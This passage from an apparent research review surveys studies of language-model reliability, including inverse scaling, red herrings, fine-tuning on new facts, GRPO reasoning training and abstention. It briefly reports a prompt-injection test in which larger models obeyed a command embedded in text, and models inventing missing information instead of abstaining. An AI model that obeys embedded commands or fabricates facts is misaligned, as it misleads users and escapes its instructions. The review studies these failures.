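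Consistent outcomes also count for little in the overall score, which is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcomes make up only a third of the consistency score, so raising outcome consistency from 0.5 to 1 would add less than 0.06 to the overall score. Most models already handled technical faults and changed formats well, so those measures had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are subjective and recommend looking at the measures that matter for a given use. They leave safety out of the average so that good scores elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster.

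As GAIA tasks became harder, some models became steadily more consistent and others less consistent. This is unsurprising, because the measure counts a model that fails a task every time as fully consistent. Models' confidence matched their results slightly less well on harder tasks.

In the office tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra could repeat most of its successes and Kimi-K3 could not, which suggests that consistency differs greatly even among strong models. These tests used different tasks from the 24-month comparison, so they can't show whether the trend has changed.

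### Errors that lead to more errors

A model can also become less accurate within a single long answer, because each claim it writes becomes part of the text it continues. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that such errors build up faster in bigger models. Chakrabarti asked eleven open models for long factual answers, checked each claim, and estimated each model's share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and how much that share rose by the end. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, one of three sets of questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

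| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Odds of an unsupported claim rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 2.1 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 2.7 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 2.2 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 3.1 |

The relative rise is much larger in the biggest model than in the smallest, but the biggest model still makes the fewest unsupported claims at the end of an answer. The title's claim that reliability gets worse with scale is therefore misleading for these questions. On the other two sets, the 32-billion-parameter model appeared worse than the 14-billion one by the end, at 45% against 36% on one set and 85% against 70% on the other, though the first difference is very uncertain.

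The study's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in the relative rise in unsupported claims, depends heavily on where the models started. The 32-billion-parameter model began with 14% of its claims unsupported, while the smaller model it is compared with began with 90%. The smaller model's share could rise by at most 11% in relative terms before reaching 100%. Odds have no such ceiling, and on LongFact++ the odds of an unsupported claim still rise more in the larger models. So errors may well build up faster with scale, but by much less than 39-fold.

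Chakrabarti also found that an unsupported claim is more likely to follow another unsupported claim than a supported one. The ratio of the two chances grew from 1.08 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying by the ratios shows that the chance after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 80% to 50%. The ratio may have grown partly because a larger model's errors are more concentrated in the obscure parts of an answer. Chakrabarti tried to reduce this effect by using only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but one answer can still cover both familiar and obscure details.

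An intervention provides better evidence that early errors cause later ones. At risky points in an answer, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to make the original model less likely to choose words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. But the stronger model's probabilities reflect its knowledge of the facts, so some of the improvement may come from that knowledge and not from stopping early errors from causing later ones.

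## Items that look familiar but have a different answer

Repeated tries are least likely to help on items that look familiar but have a different answer, such as the exploding projectile, where a model may make the same mistake every time. A model can even get worse on these items as it learns more, because the familiar case can mislead it only after it has learned that case.

### How learning more can lower accuracy

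Suppose we ask a model to write a quote that starts with "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". A very weak model hasn't learned the proverb, so it has little tendency to choose "fonder". A better model learns "fonder" strongly, because that ending appears many times in its training text and "heavy" hardly ever does. Only later, if at all, does it learn to follow the instruction instead of the proverb.

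A little arithmetic shows what this does to error rates. Let f be the share of items whose familiar answer the model knows, and g the share of those on which it also takes account of a change to the question. If there are two options, and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the familiar answer, its accuracy is

ordinary items: f + (1 − f)/2

altered items: f × g + (1 − f)/2

Whenever g is below one half, knowing more familiar answers lowers accuracy on the altered items. The table uses invented values.

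| Model | f | g | Errors on ordinary items | Errors on altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | – | 50% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| Large | 98% | 70% | 1% | 30% |

From the small model to the medium one, errors on ordinary items fall fivefold, while errors on altered items rise far above what guessing would produce. From the medium model to the large one, errors on ordinary items fall tenfold, while errors on altered items fall less than threefold.

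### Tasks on which larger models did worse

An early example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions, including the one about Elvis Perkins, that invite a popular misconception or a tempting guess. Larger models of the time gave more false answers to these questions than smaller ones did.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more such tasks, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes. Contestants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, so the organisers also tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case a result was only a quirk of GPT-3. Wrong answer keys can't explain the results, because paid workers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the questions they checked in every task.

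Wei, Kim and colleagues then ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The last column of the table shows the trend with PaLM included.

| Task | What the model has to do | Tempting mistake | Trend up to PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
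| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains an error | Correct the error | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quote with a different word | Use the famous ending | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Treat π as 462 | Use the normal value | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | Judge the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Reject it, though it is valid | U-shaped |
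| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue the pattern | Inverse |
| NeQA | Say what a beagle is *not* a type of | Ignore the "not" | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to two significant figures | Round to two decimal places | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would explain an event | Pick a fact already given | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by how it turned out | U-shaped |
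| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem after many solved examples | Copy the last example's answer | Improving |

NeQA tests the same slip as the thermodynamics question from Wu and Lo, in which small models seemed to miss the word "doesn't".

Recovery was often incomplete. The largest PaLM model scored close to chance on NeQA, and on Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens it did the same as or worse than the smallest one. Wei and colleagues suggest the same explanation as in the invented example, that medium-sized models learn an easier "distractor task" and only large ones can ignore it. They call this speculative and didn't test it.

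A high score for a small model doesn't always reflect ability. In the Modus Tollens task, the right answer to every question is "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores 100%. Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%, but this drop may reflect only a change in preferred answer rather than a loss of logical skill. The larger models' answers were still wrong, and McKenzie and colleagues worry that people will find these errors hard to spot because they often make the same mistake themselves.

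Performance on Prompt Injection followed an inverted U. Models improved until they had used about 10²¹ training operations, by which point they could follow the examples and repeat the sentence. Beyond that they got worse, because the useful ability to follow instructions led them to obey the command inside the sentence.

McKenzie and colleagues had results for GPT-4, the strongest model of 2023, on only a few of the tasks. It was almost perfect on Modus Tollens and did well on Into the Unknown, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

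Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, reran nine of the eleven tasks on three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The models still had some trouble with Memo Trap, where Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it, while the two OpenAI models improved as they reasoned more. These models differ from GPT-3 in data and training as well as size, so the results show that they mostly avoid the old traps, but not that scale is the reason.

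### How common are such tasks?

A contest that rewards inverse scaling shows that it exists, but not how often it happens. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in ordinary tests, using models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% of the problems in a set of science and maths questions and on 11.3% of those in a reading test, with other tests in between. The paper calls the effect on these problems very large by statistical standards, but selecting problems on which small models happened to win produces a large gap even if chance produced many of the wins. Requiring short answers reversed the ranking, which suggests a less worrying explanation than missing knowledge.

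Something similar happens with models that take images as input. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 kinds of task on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of four model families, including jigsaw puzzles and comparing several views of one scene. A further 29 kinds showed the same reversal in exactly two families. The paper compares pairs of models, and with enough pairs some reversals will occur by chance. Most of the tasks also don't obviously resemble familiar problems with different answers, so the reversals may have other causes.

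### Birds against the wrong background

In public models, size changes together with data and training method. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied size alone. In one of their datasets, most waterbirds are pictured against water and most landbirds against land. A network that relies on the background can do well on average but will fail on a waterbird standing in a field. The other dataset consists of portraits in which most blonde people are women, so blonde men are the exceptions.

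During training, the researchers gave rare groups extra weight so that all four combinations of label and background (or of hair colour and gender) counted equally. They then measured each network's error on the group it handled worst. On the portraits, the smallest network got 25.6% of that group wrong, and the error rose above 60% as the networks grew. On the birds, the lowest error was 26.6%, from a fairly small model, while models large enough to fit every training example had errors of at least 42.4%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

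Their explanation is that a large network can memorise the exceptions one by one, so it doesn't need a rule that covers them. One of their artificial datasets illustrates this with 3,000 training examples and two features. The misleading feature agrees with the right label in 90% of the examples, while the genuine feature is always relevant but noisy. A network that relies on the misleading feature has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The published noise levels imply that the best rule based on the genuine feature alone gets about 16% of examples wrong, which leaves about 480 to memorise. If a large network tends towards the solution with less to memorise, it will rely on the misleading feature. A small network can't memorise so many examples, and the extra weight increases the penalty for errors on the exceptions, so it does better with the genuine feature.

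If the exceptions make up half of the data instead, a model that relies on the misleading feature has to memorise 1,500 examples, so the feature loses its advantage. In that version, the large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones. So whether size helped or hurt depended on the mix of training examples.

Increasing model size did harm only when the researchers gave rare groups extra weight, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also points out. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so increasing size neither worsened the problem nor solved it. The models that got worse with size also fitted their training data perfectly, which large language models generally don't do. The 2025 paper also proves that relying on a misleading feature can improve accuracy on new cases like those in the training data. A developer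 who chooses models by average accuracy may therefore favour ones that rely on the background.

### Red herrings in an economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) measured the effect of misleading surface features by giving models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The problems themselves are typically about 226 words long and don't appear in any public source. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request to explain the answer and five times without.

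The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (standard error 2.7). Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the worst affected lost 27.3 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the red herring. The models still gave full explanations with the red herring, and their answers followed from their written reasoning about as often as without it. The reasoning itself changed, so a reader who checks only whether an answer is well argued would miss the error.

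Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for models that reason by default, a loss of 11.4 points, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for models with no reasoning mode, a loss of 13.9 points. The difference between these losses isn't statistically significant. But a model can only lose answers it would otherwise have got right, and as a share of those answers, the reasoning models lost 17% and the others 31%. This comparison is rough because only five models had no reasoning mode, but it is consistent with stronger models being somewhat less easily misled.

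The models had also rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by the model's rating of the version without the red herring.

| Model's own rating | Correct without red herring | Correct with red herring | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% |
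| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% |

The harm was greatest where the model expected an easy problem. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because 42% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter had no correct answers to lose, compared with 14% in the easiest. When Akimitsu left out these pairs, the trend weakened and was only marginally significant. The last column adjusts for them differently and still shows a decline, though a less steep one.

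"Easy" here means that the model rated the problem as easy, and the models were poor at judging difficulty. Their difficulty ratings had a correlation of only −0.19 with their accuracy, and accuracy was about the same in the two quarters of problems they rated easiest. They rated problems 0.18 points easier when the red herring was present, though a difference that small could be due to chance. A system that sends problems to a person only when the model rates them as difficult would therefore miss many of these errors.

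The red herring also made reasoning models slightly less consistent over the five tries, while models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent and tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Repeated tries might therefore reveal some of the reasoning models' errors, but they would be less useful for the other models.

### When thinking longer makes it worse

Gema and colleagues found questions that models answer less accurately when they reason for longer, even though longer reasoning should help a model notice a change in a familiar question. One question mentions a board game and a video game, adds details such as a 13% probability that they come from abroad, and asks how many games there are. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. When allowed to reason at length, it considered 2 several times, but then treated the 13% as relevant because it was so precise, multiplied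 13 by 2 and answered 26.

Across 2,500 questions of this type, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, whether the researchers asked for more reasoning or left the length to the model. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five irrelevant details, but only when the length was left to the model. In that case, confusion may have caused the long reasoning rather than resulted from it. OpenAI's o3 stayed above 95%.

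The damage came mainly from irrelevant numbers and program code, which look like material for a calculation. Irrelevant remarks about philosophy or psychology lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, and more reasoning did no harm on school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added.

The researchers also worded simple counting questions like famous mathematical paradoxes. The models did much worse on these, apparently because the familiar wording led them to treat the questions as difficult problems. When the researchers added more distracting sentences, o3 became more accurate, at least when they controlled how much it reasoned. They suggest that the extra sentences made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 focused on the actual question.

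### Trick questions on SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and includes trick questions. The benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Nine people with no special training averaged 83.7%.

Models have improved quickly on SimpleBench. In the November 2025 leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 17.8%, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable took the lead with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% as of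 8 September 2026, and puts both above the human average.

That lead over people is too small to mean much, because each of the nine people answered only 25 questions. The change over time is much clearer. The error rate fell about sixfold, from 82.2% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for Fable 5.1, on questions that were chosen because models got them wrong and people didn't.

Model size alone doesn't explain these scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 23.0%, only about 3 points more than the newer Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. DeepSeek V3 scored 18.9%, while V3.1, a later model of the same size, scored 40.0%. Better training evidently accounts for much of the improvement, but we can't tell from the scores whether it taught the models to read carefully in general or gave them practice on similar questions.

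### What growth fixed and what examples fixed

PaLM provides the clearest evidence that increasing model size can help, because Wei and colleagues kept the Inverse Scaling Prize's original prompts and compared models from one family. Of the eleven tasks on which performance had fallen as models grew, six showed a U-shaped trend, with performance rising again at larger sizes, and four continued to get worse.

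Adding one solved example to the prompt helped on those four tasks. Three of the trends became U-shaped and the fourth, Redefine, became flat. When the example also spelled out its reasoning, PaLM models of all sizes were almost perfect on Modus Tollens. Even the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, could handle the argument once shown how, so its size hadn't been the obstacle. On Redefine, the added reasoning helped only the largest model, by about 6 points.

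Changing the training data can also work. Sagawa and colleagues discarded most of the common cases until the groups were balanced. A large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the original, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. But this requires the developer to know which feature is misleading and to label the examples that break the pattern.

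Examples also have to match the cases the model will face. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Without examples, longer reasoning often led models to put too much weight on sleep and stress and too little on hours of study. For one student whose real grade was 7.3 out of 10, Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without extended reasoning, 6.7 after a little and 5 after a lot. Examples of other students' grades largely corrected this.

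The researchers then made a version in which students who studied more got better grades overall, but worse grades within each group. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 points with examples from the right group and 1.2 to 1.5 points with examples from another group, even though the relationship between study and grades was equally negative in both. Additional reasoning didn't reduce the larger error.

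## What fine-tuning and reasoning training change

DeepSeek V3.1 scored twice as high as V3 on SimpleBench's trick questions, although both models are the same size. This section covers how each training method affects performance on hard cases, and whether it helps as much on those as on easy ones.

### Teaching a model unfamiliar facts

If a model lacks a rare fact, an obvious remedy is to fine-tune it on that fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects the facts a model already knows. They used a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 and simple questions, such as who founded an organisation. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded its most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the facts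 into four groups. The most probable answer was always right for 24% of facts and sometimes right for 23%. For another 17%, only sampled answers were ever right, and for the remaining 36% the model never gave the right answer.

Researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on equally large sets of facts, varying the share that the model didn't already know. The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, they had learned few of the unknown facts, and including those facts had done no harm. After 50 passes they had learned all of them and did worse on other facts. The damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned, and it spread to kinds of questions not in the fine-tuning data.

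The table shows accuracy on test facts, none of which were in the fine-tuning data, for copies that learned only one group of facts.

| Fine-tuned on facts the model recalled | Training | Test facts: always recalled | Sometimes | Only in random answers | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Short | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Sometimes | Short | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| Never | Short | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
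| Never | Long | 55.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 3.2% |

Long training on unknown facts raised the error rate on the easiest test facts from 4.4% to 44.2%. Short training on half-known facts helped the most, and nearly all of the improvement was on other half-known facts. Fine-tuning seems to make a model better at using what it has already learned. It seems to add new facts only when they are taught one by one, which makes the model worse on other facts. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), describes a possible mechanism in which a model that has learned new facts becomes more likely to produce their answers in unrelated contexts.

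Huang and colleagues found that adding examples of a rare task to a model's initial training can make up for the model's small size. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that adding such examples after initial training is riskier, although their study tested only one model and only short factual answers.

They also replaced the answers to the unknown facts in the training data with "I don't know". When half the training facts were known and half unknown, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Relabelling also prevented most of the damage from longer training.

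### Preference training and confidence

Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers like those that people or another model preferred when comparing pairs. This can worsen calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The loss in initial training penalises a mismatch between the two, but preference training has no built-in penalty for it.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions from MMLU matched its accuracy closely after initial training and much less closely after the later stages. Those stages included preference training and other changes, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline preference training caused.

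*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how each stage of training affects abstention, though not calibration. It tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Fine-tuning on sample conversations and then preference training generally made the models better at declining questions that have no definite answer. However, fine-tuning on conversations made them much worse at declining questions with missing information. Reasoning training came last and made abstention worse. So preference training doesn't necessarily make a model less willing to admit ignorance, even if it makes the model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

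### Why an unsolved problem gives no signal

Reasoning training works by comparing a model's own attempts. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and makes the steps in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

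If one of eight attempts is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problem then has no effect on the model. The same happens when all eight are right, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem.

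This makes training very uneven across levels of difficulty. If the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 10% the figure is 57%, at 1% it is 8%, and at 0.1% it is 0.8%. The model therefore learns from its hardest solvable problems in only about one group in a hundred, and never from problems it cannot solve.

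Training on easier problems can still improve results on hard ones if the same method works on both. In versions of the training that score a wrong answer −1 and don't subtract the group average, a group of eight failures also pushes the model away from those answers, but there is no correct answer to reinforce.

### Small models trained on easier problems

If very hard problems rarely give a training signal, leaving them out should save computation without losing much. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, tested this with GRPO on three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained each model once on all five difficulty levels of the MATH problems and once on only the easiest three.

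| Parameters | Accuracy after training on all levels | After training on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 46.9% |

Training on the easier levels took about 45% as many steps. It even raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard problems it was not trained on, from 24.9% to 29.0% on level 4 and from 12.5% to 14.9% on level 5. A random sample from all levels, the same size as the easy set, gave worse results than the full set, so the benefit did not come from training on less data.

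Yadav and colleagues also trained the models on GSM8K's school math problems. The two larger models then did better on MATH questions with numerical answers than they did after training on MATH itself. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% after training on GSM8K, compared with 39.4% after training on the easier MATH levels. The smallest model did worse after training on GSM8K, scoring 16.3% compared with 22.1%.

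Hard problems waste time, but it is less obvious why they should also do harm. Yadav and colleagues suggest that rare successes make the training signal erratic. The reward may also have contributed, because it depended on the answer's format as well as its correctness. When every answer to a hard problem was wrong, differences in format could still change the model.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed more than 85% of the time on level 5 problems, whichever problems it was trained on. Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse in models with more than 70 billion parameters, which can solve enough hard problems to learn from them, but they did not test any models that large.

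### New abilities or more dependable old ones

Reasoning training gets no signal from problems the model never solves, which suggests that it mostly makes a model more dependable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reasoning training on maths, programming and visual problems, allowing up to hundreds of tries per problem and in some cases more. The trained models did better on a single try, but the originals overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

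A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Before training, a model solves an easy problem on 50% of tries and a hard one on 2%. Afterwards, it solves the easy one on 95% and the hard one on 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to about 48% because the gain on the easy problem is larger than the loss on the hard one. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 61% because the model now usually fails all 256 tries at the hard problem.

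Training similarly left the real models with more problems that they solved nearly 100% of the time, but also more that they never solved. The original models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Researchers checked by hand 25 hard GSM8K problems that one original model got right and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its success on that sample.

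The table sets out what the two positions predict.

| | Training makes existing abilities dependable | Training adds abilities |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 on problems the original sometimes solves | Rises | Rises |
| pass@1 on problems it never solves in hundreds of tries | Stays near zero | Rises on some |
| pass@256 on a hard test | Stays level or falls | Rises, unless losses elsewhere cancel the gains |

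Ordinary test scores, which mostly report pass@1, can't settle the matter because both sides expect them to rise.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) base a reply on the last cell. They tracked individual problems while training a model with 7 billion parameters. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved, so the total number solved fell. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a problem with a 0.1% success rate still has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries.

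Chen and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training focusing mostly on problems where it can no longer raise pass@256. A model that solves a problem on one try in eight is already almost certain to solve it within 256 tries. Further training on that problem only narrows the range of answers the model gives, which can make rare solutions to other problems disappear. They therefore designed a version of the training that concentrates on problems the model seldom or never solves and gives less weight to successes.

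| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After the new version | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The rise on AIME, a high-school maths competition, amounts to only three of its 30 problems. On two other hard tests, pass@256 was almost the same as the original model's. The new version therefore clearly avoids the losses, but the evidence that it adds abilities is weaker. Its pass@1 is also somewhat lower, and pass@1 matters more than pass@256 to someone who needs one answer.

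Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, makes a larger difference. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model did better than the original at every number of tries. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues showed the model only about 20 worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, then applied GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the originals, whereas ordinary reasoning training lowered it by 0.5. This is evidence against the claim that the limit is fixed, but it also fits Yue and colleagues' account, since the new methods came from a teacher.

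*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) has the most detailed breakdown of what improves. Yang compared 20 trained models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) to their starting models and split each change in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* is answering within the length limit, *reliability* is being right more often after finishing, and *reach* is solving problems on which the starting model finished eight tries and got them all wrong. Because a model can fail eight times by bad luck, Yang subtracted from reach the cases where the two models' roles were reversed.

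On physics problems, with each model limited to the length used in its training, finishing added an average of 1.7 points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five still counted as new after further tries and a reading of the answers. In a separate sample, every step that made a trained model's answer right also appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts, though the starting model often failed to carry it through.

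These starting models had already learned from the reasoning of stronger models, which may have left less for the training to add. None of the studies in this dispute tested reasoning training at the scale leading companies use. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cautious consensus that the training sharpens abilities where a model already succeeds and may produce new ones near the edge of what it can do. For problems far beyond that edge, the studies give little reason to expect improvement without a teacher or a series of intermediate problems.

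### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Some tasks are hard for language models because the right answer is improbable as text. In a 2023 paper, *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues showed that five language models did worse when the correct output was an unlikely string of words, even in decoding shift ciphers. They argued that this was a lasting effect of learning to predict text. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding works the same way whatever the message says.

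A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason. It often did much better than the earlier models, but the pattern remained. On shift ciphers it decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable, so its error rate was six to seven times as high on the improbable ones. It also wrote longer reasoning for the improbable messages.

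The results for rare tasks were more encouraging. The researchers compared common tasks with unusual versions, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Earlier models did far worse on at least some of the unusual versions, whereas o1-preview did about equally well on both, partly because the tasks were too easy for it. On a harder sorting task, where every word began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It formed both kinds of acronym almost perfectly but needed far more reasoning for the unusual kind.

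Reasoning training therefore seems to help more with a rare procedure than with an improbable answer. However, o1-preview may differ from the earlier models in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested shift ciphers on a wider range of models, including several trained to reason. Written instructions for the task helped most on the less common shifts, and also helped weaker reasoning models such as a low-effort version of o3-mini. This suggests that rare procedures still caused some errors that clear instructions could prevent. The study did not vary how probable the messages were, so it does not show whether newer models still have difficulty with improbable answers.

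### When more reasoning helps

Test-time compute works best on tasks where a model can break a problem into steps and carry them out. One such task is counting letters, which is awkward for models because they read text in fragments. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each, with and without reasoning. Reasoning cut the error rate from 19.7% to 0.7%, and no model did worse with it on any question. Two Claude models made no errors with or without reasoning.

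Gema and colleagues, who misled models with distracting numbers, had to design new tasks to produce a clear decline in accuracy from longer reasoning. Models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned longer, and extra reasoning did little harm on most of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models had once done worse. Errors caused by scaling up a model therefore seem to have different sources from errors caused by long reasoning, and a model that no longer makes the first kind may still make the second.

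Extra reasoning can thus nearly eliminate errors on laborious questions but add errors on questions that contain tempting but irrelevant material. A user who can't tell in advance which kind of question they have will probably see fewer errors on average, but more on some of the deceptive questions.

### Questions that have no answer

A question can also be hard because the right response is to say that it can't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and who asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. AbstentionBench collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on false premises, some ask about things nobody knows, and some are maths and science problems from which the researchers removed essential information.

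Scale barely helped models recognise unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters recognised about the same share. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the versions they came from, and they abstained less even on maths and science. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often than before. The models often made up the missing information.

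Both reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating other models' written reasoning, so the 24% doesn't measure the effect of reward-based training. The Tülu models did have reward-based training, and they also abstained less after it. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why. If a model answers "I don't know" seven times and makes one lucky guess, the guess gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each "I don't know" gets about −0.4, so training makes guessing more likely. If every training problem has an answer, as in most maths collections, the model is never rewarded for recognising one that doesn't.

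The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. This may explain why simply instructing models when not to answer worked fairly well. When Kirichenko and colleagues added such instructions, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little increase in needless refusals.

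These models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate shows that developers can now train a strong model to rarely guess about obscure facts. But that test measures whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge, and a model that does may still fail to notice when a question leaves out necessary information.

### Matching the method to the case

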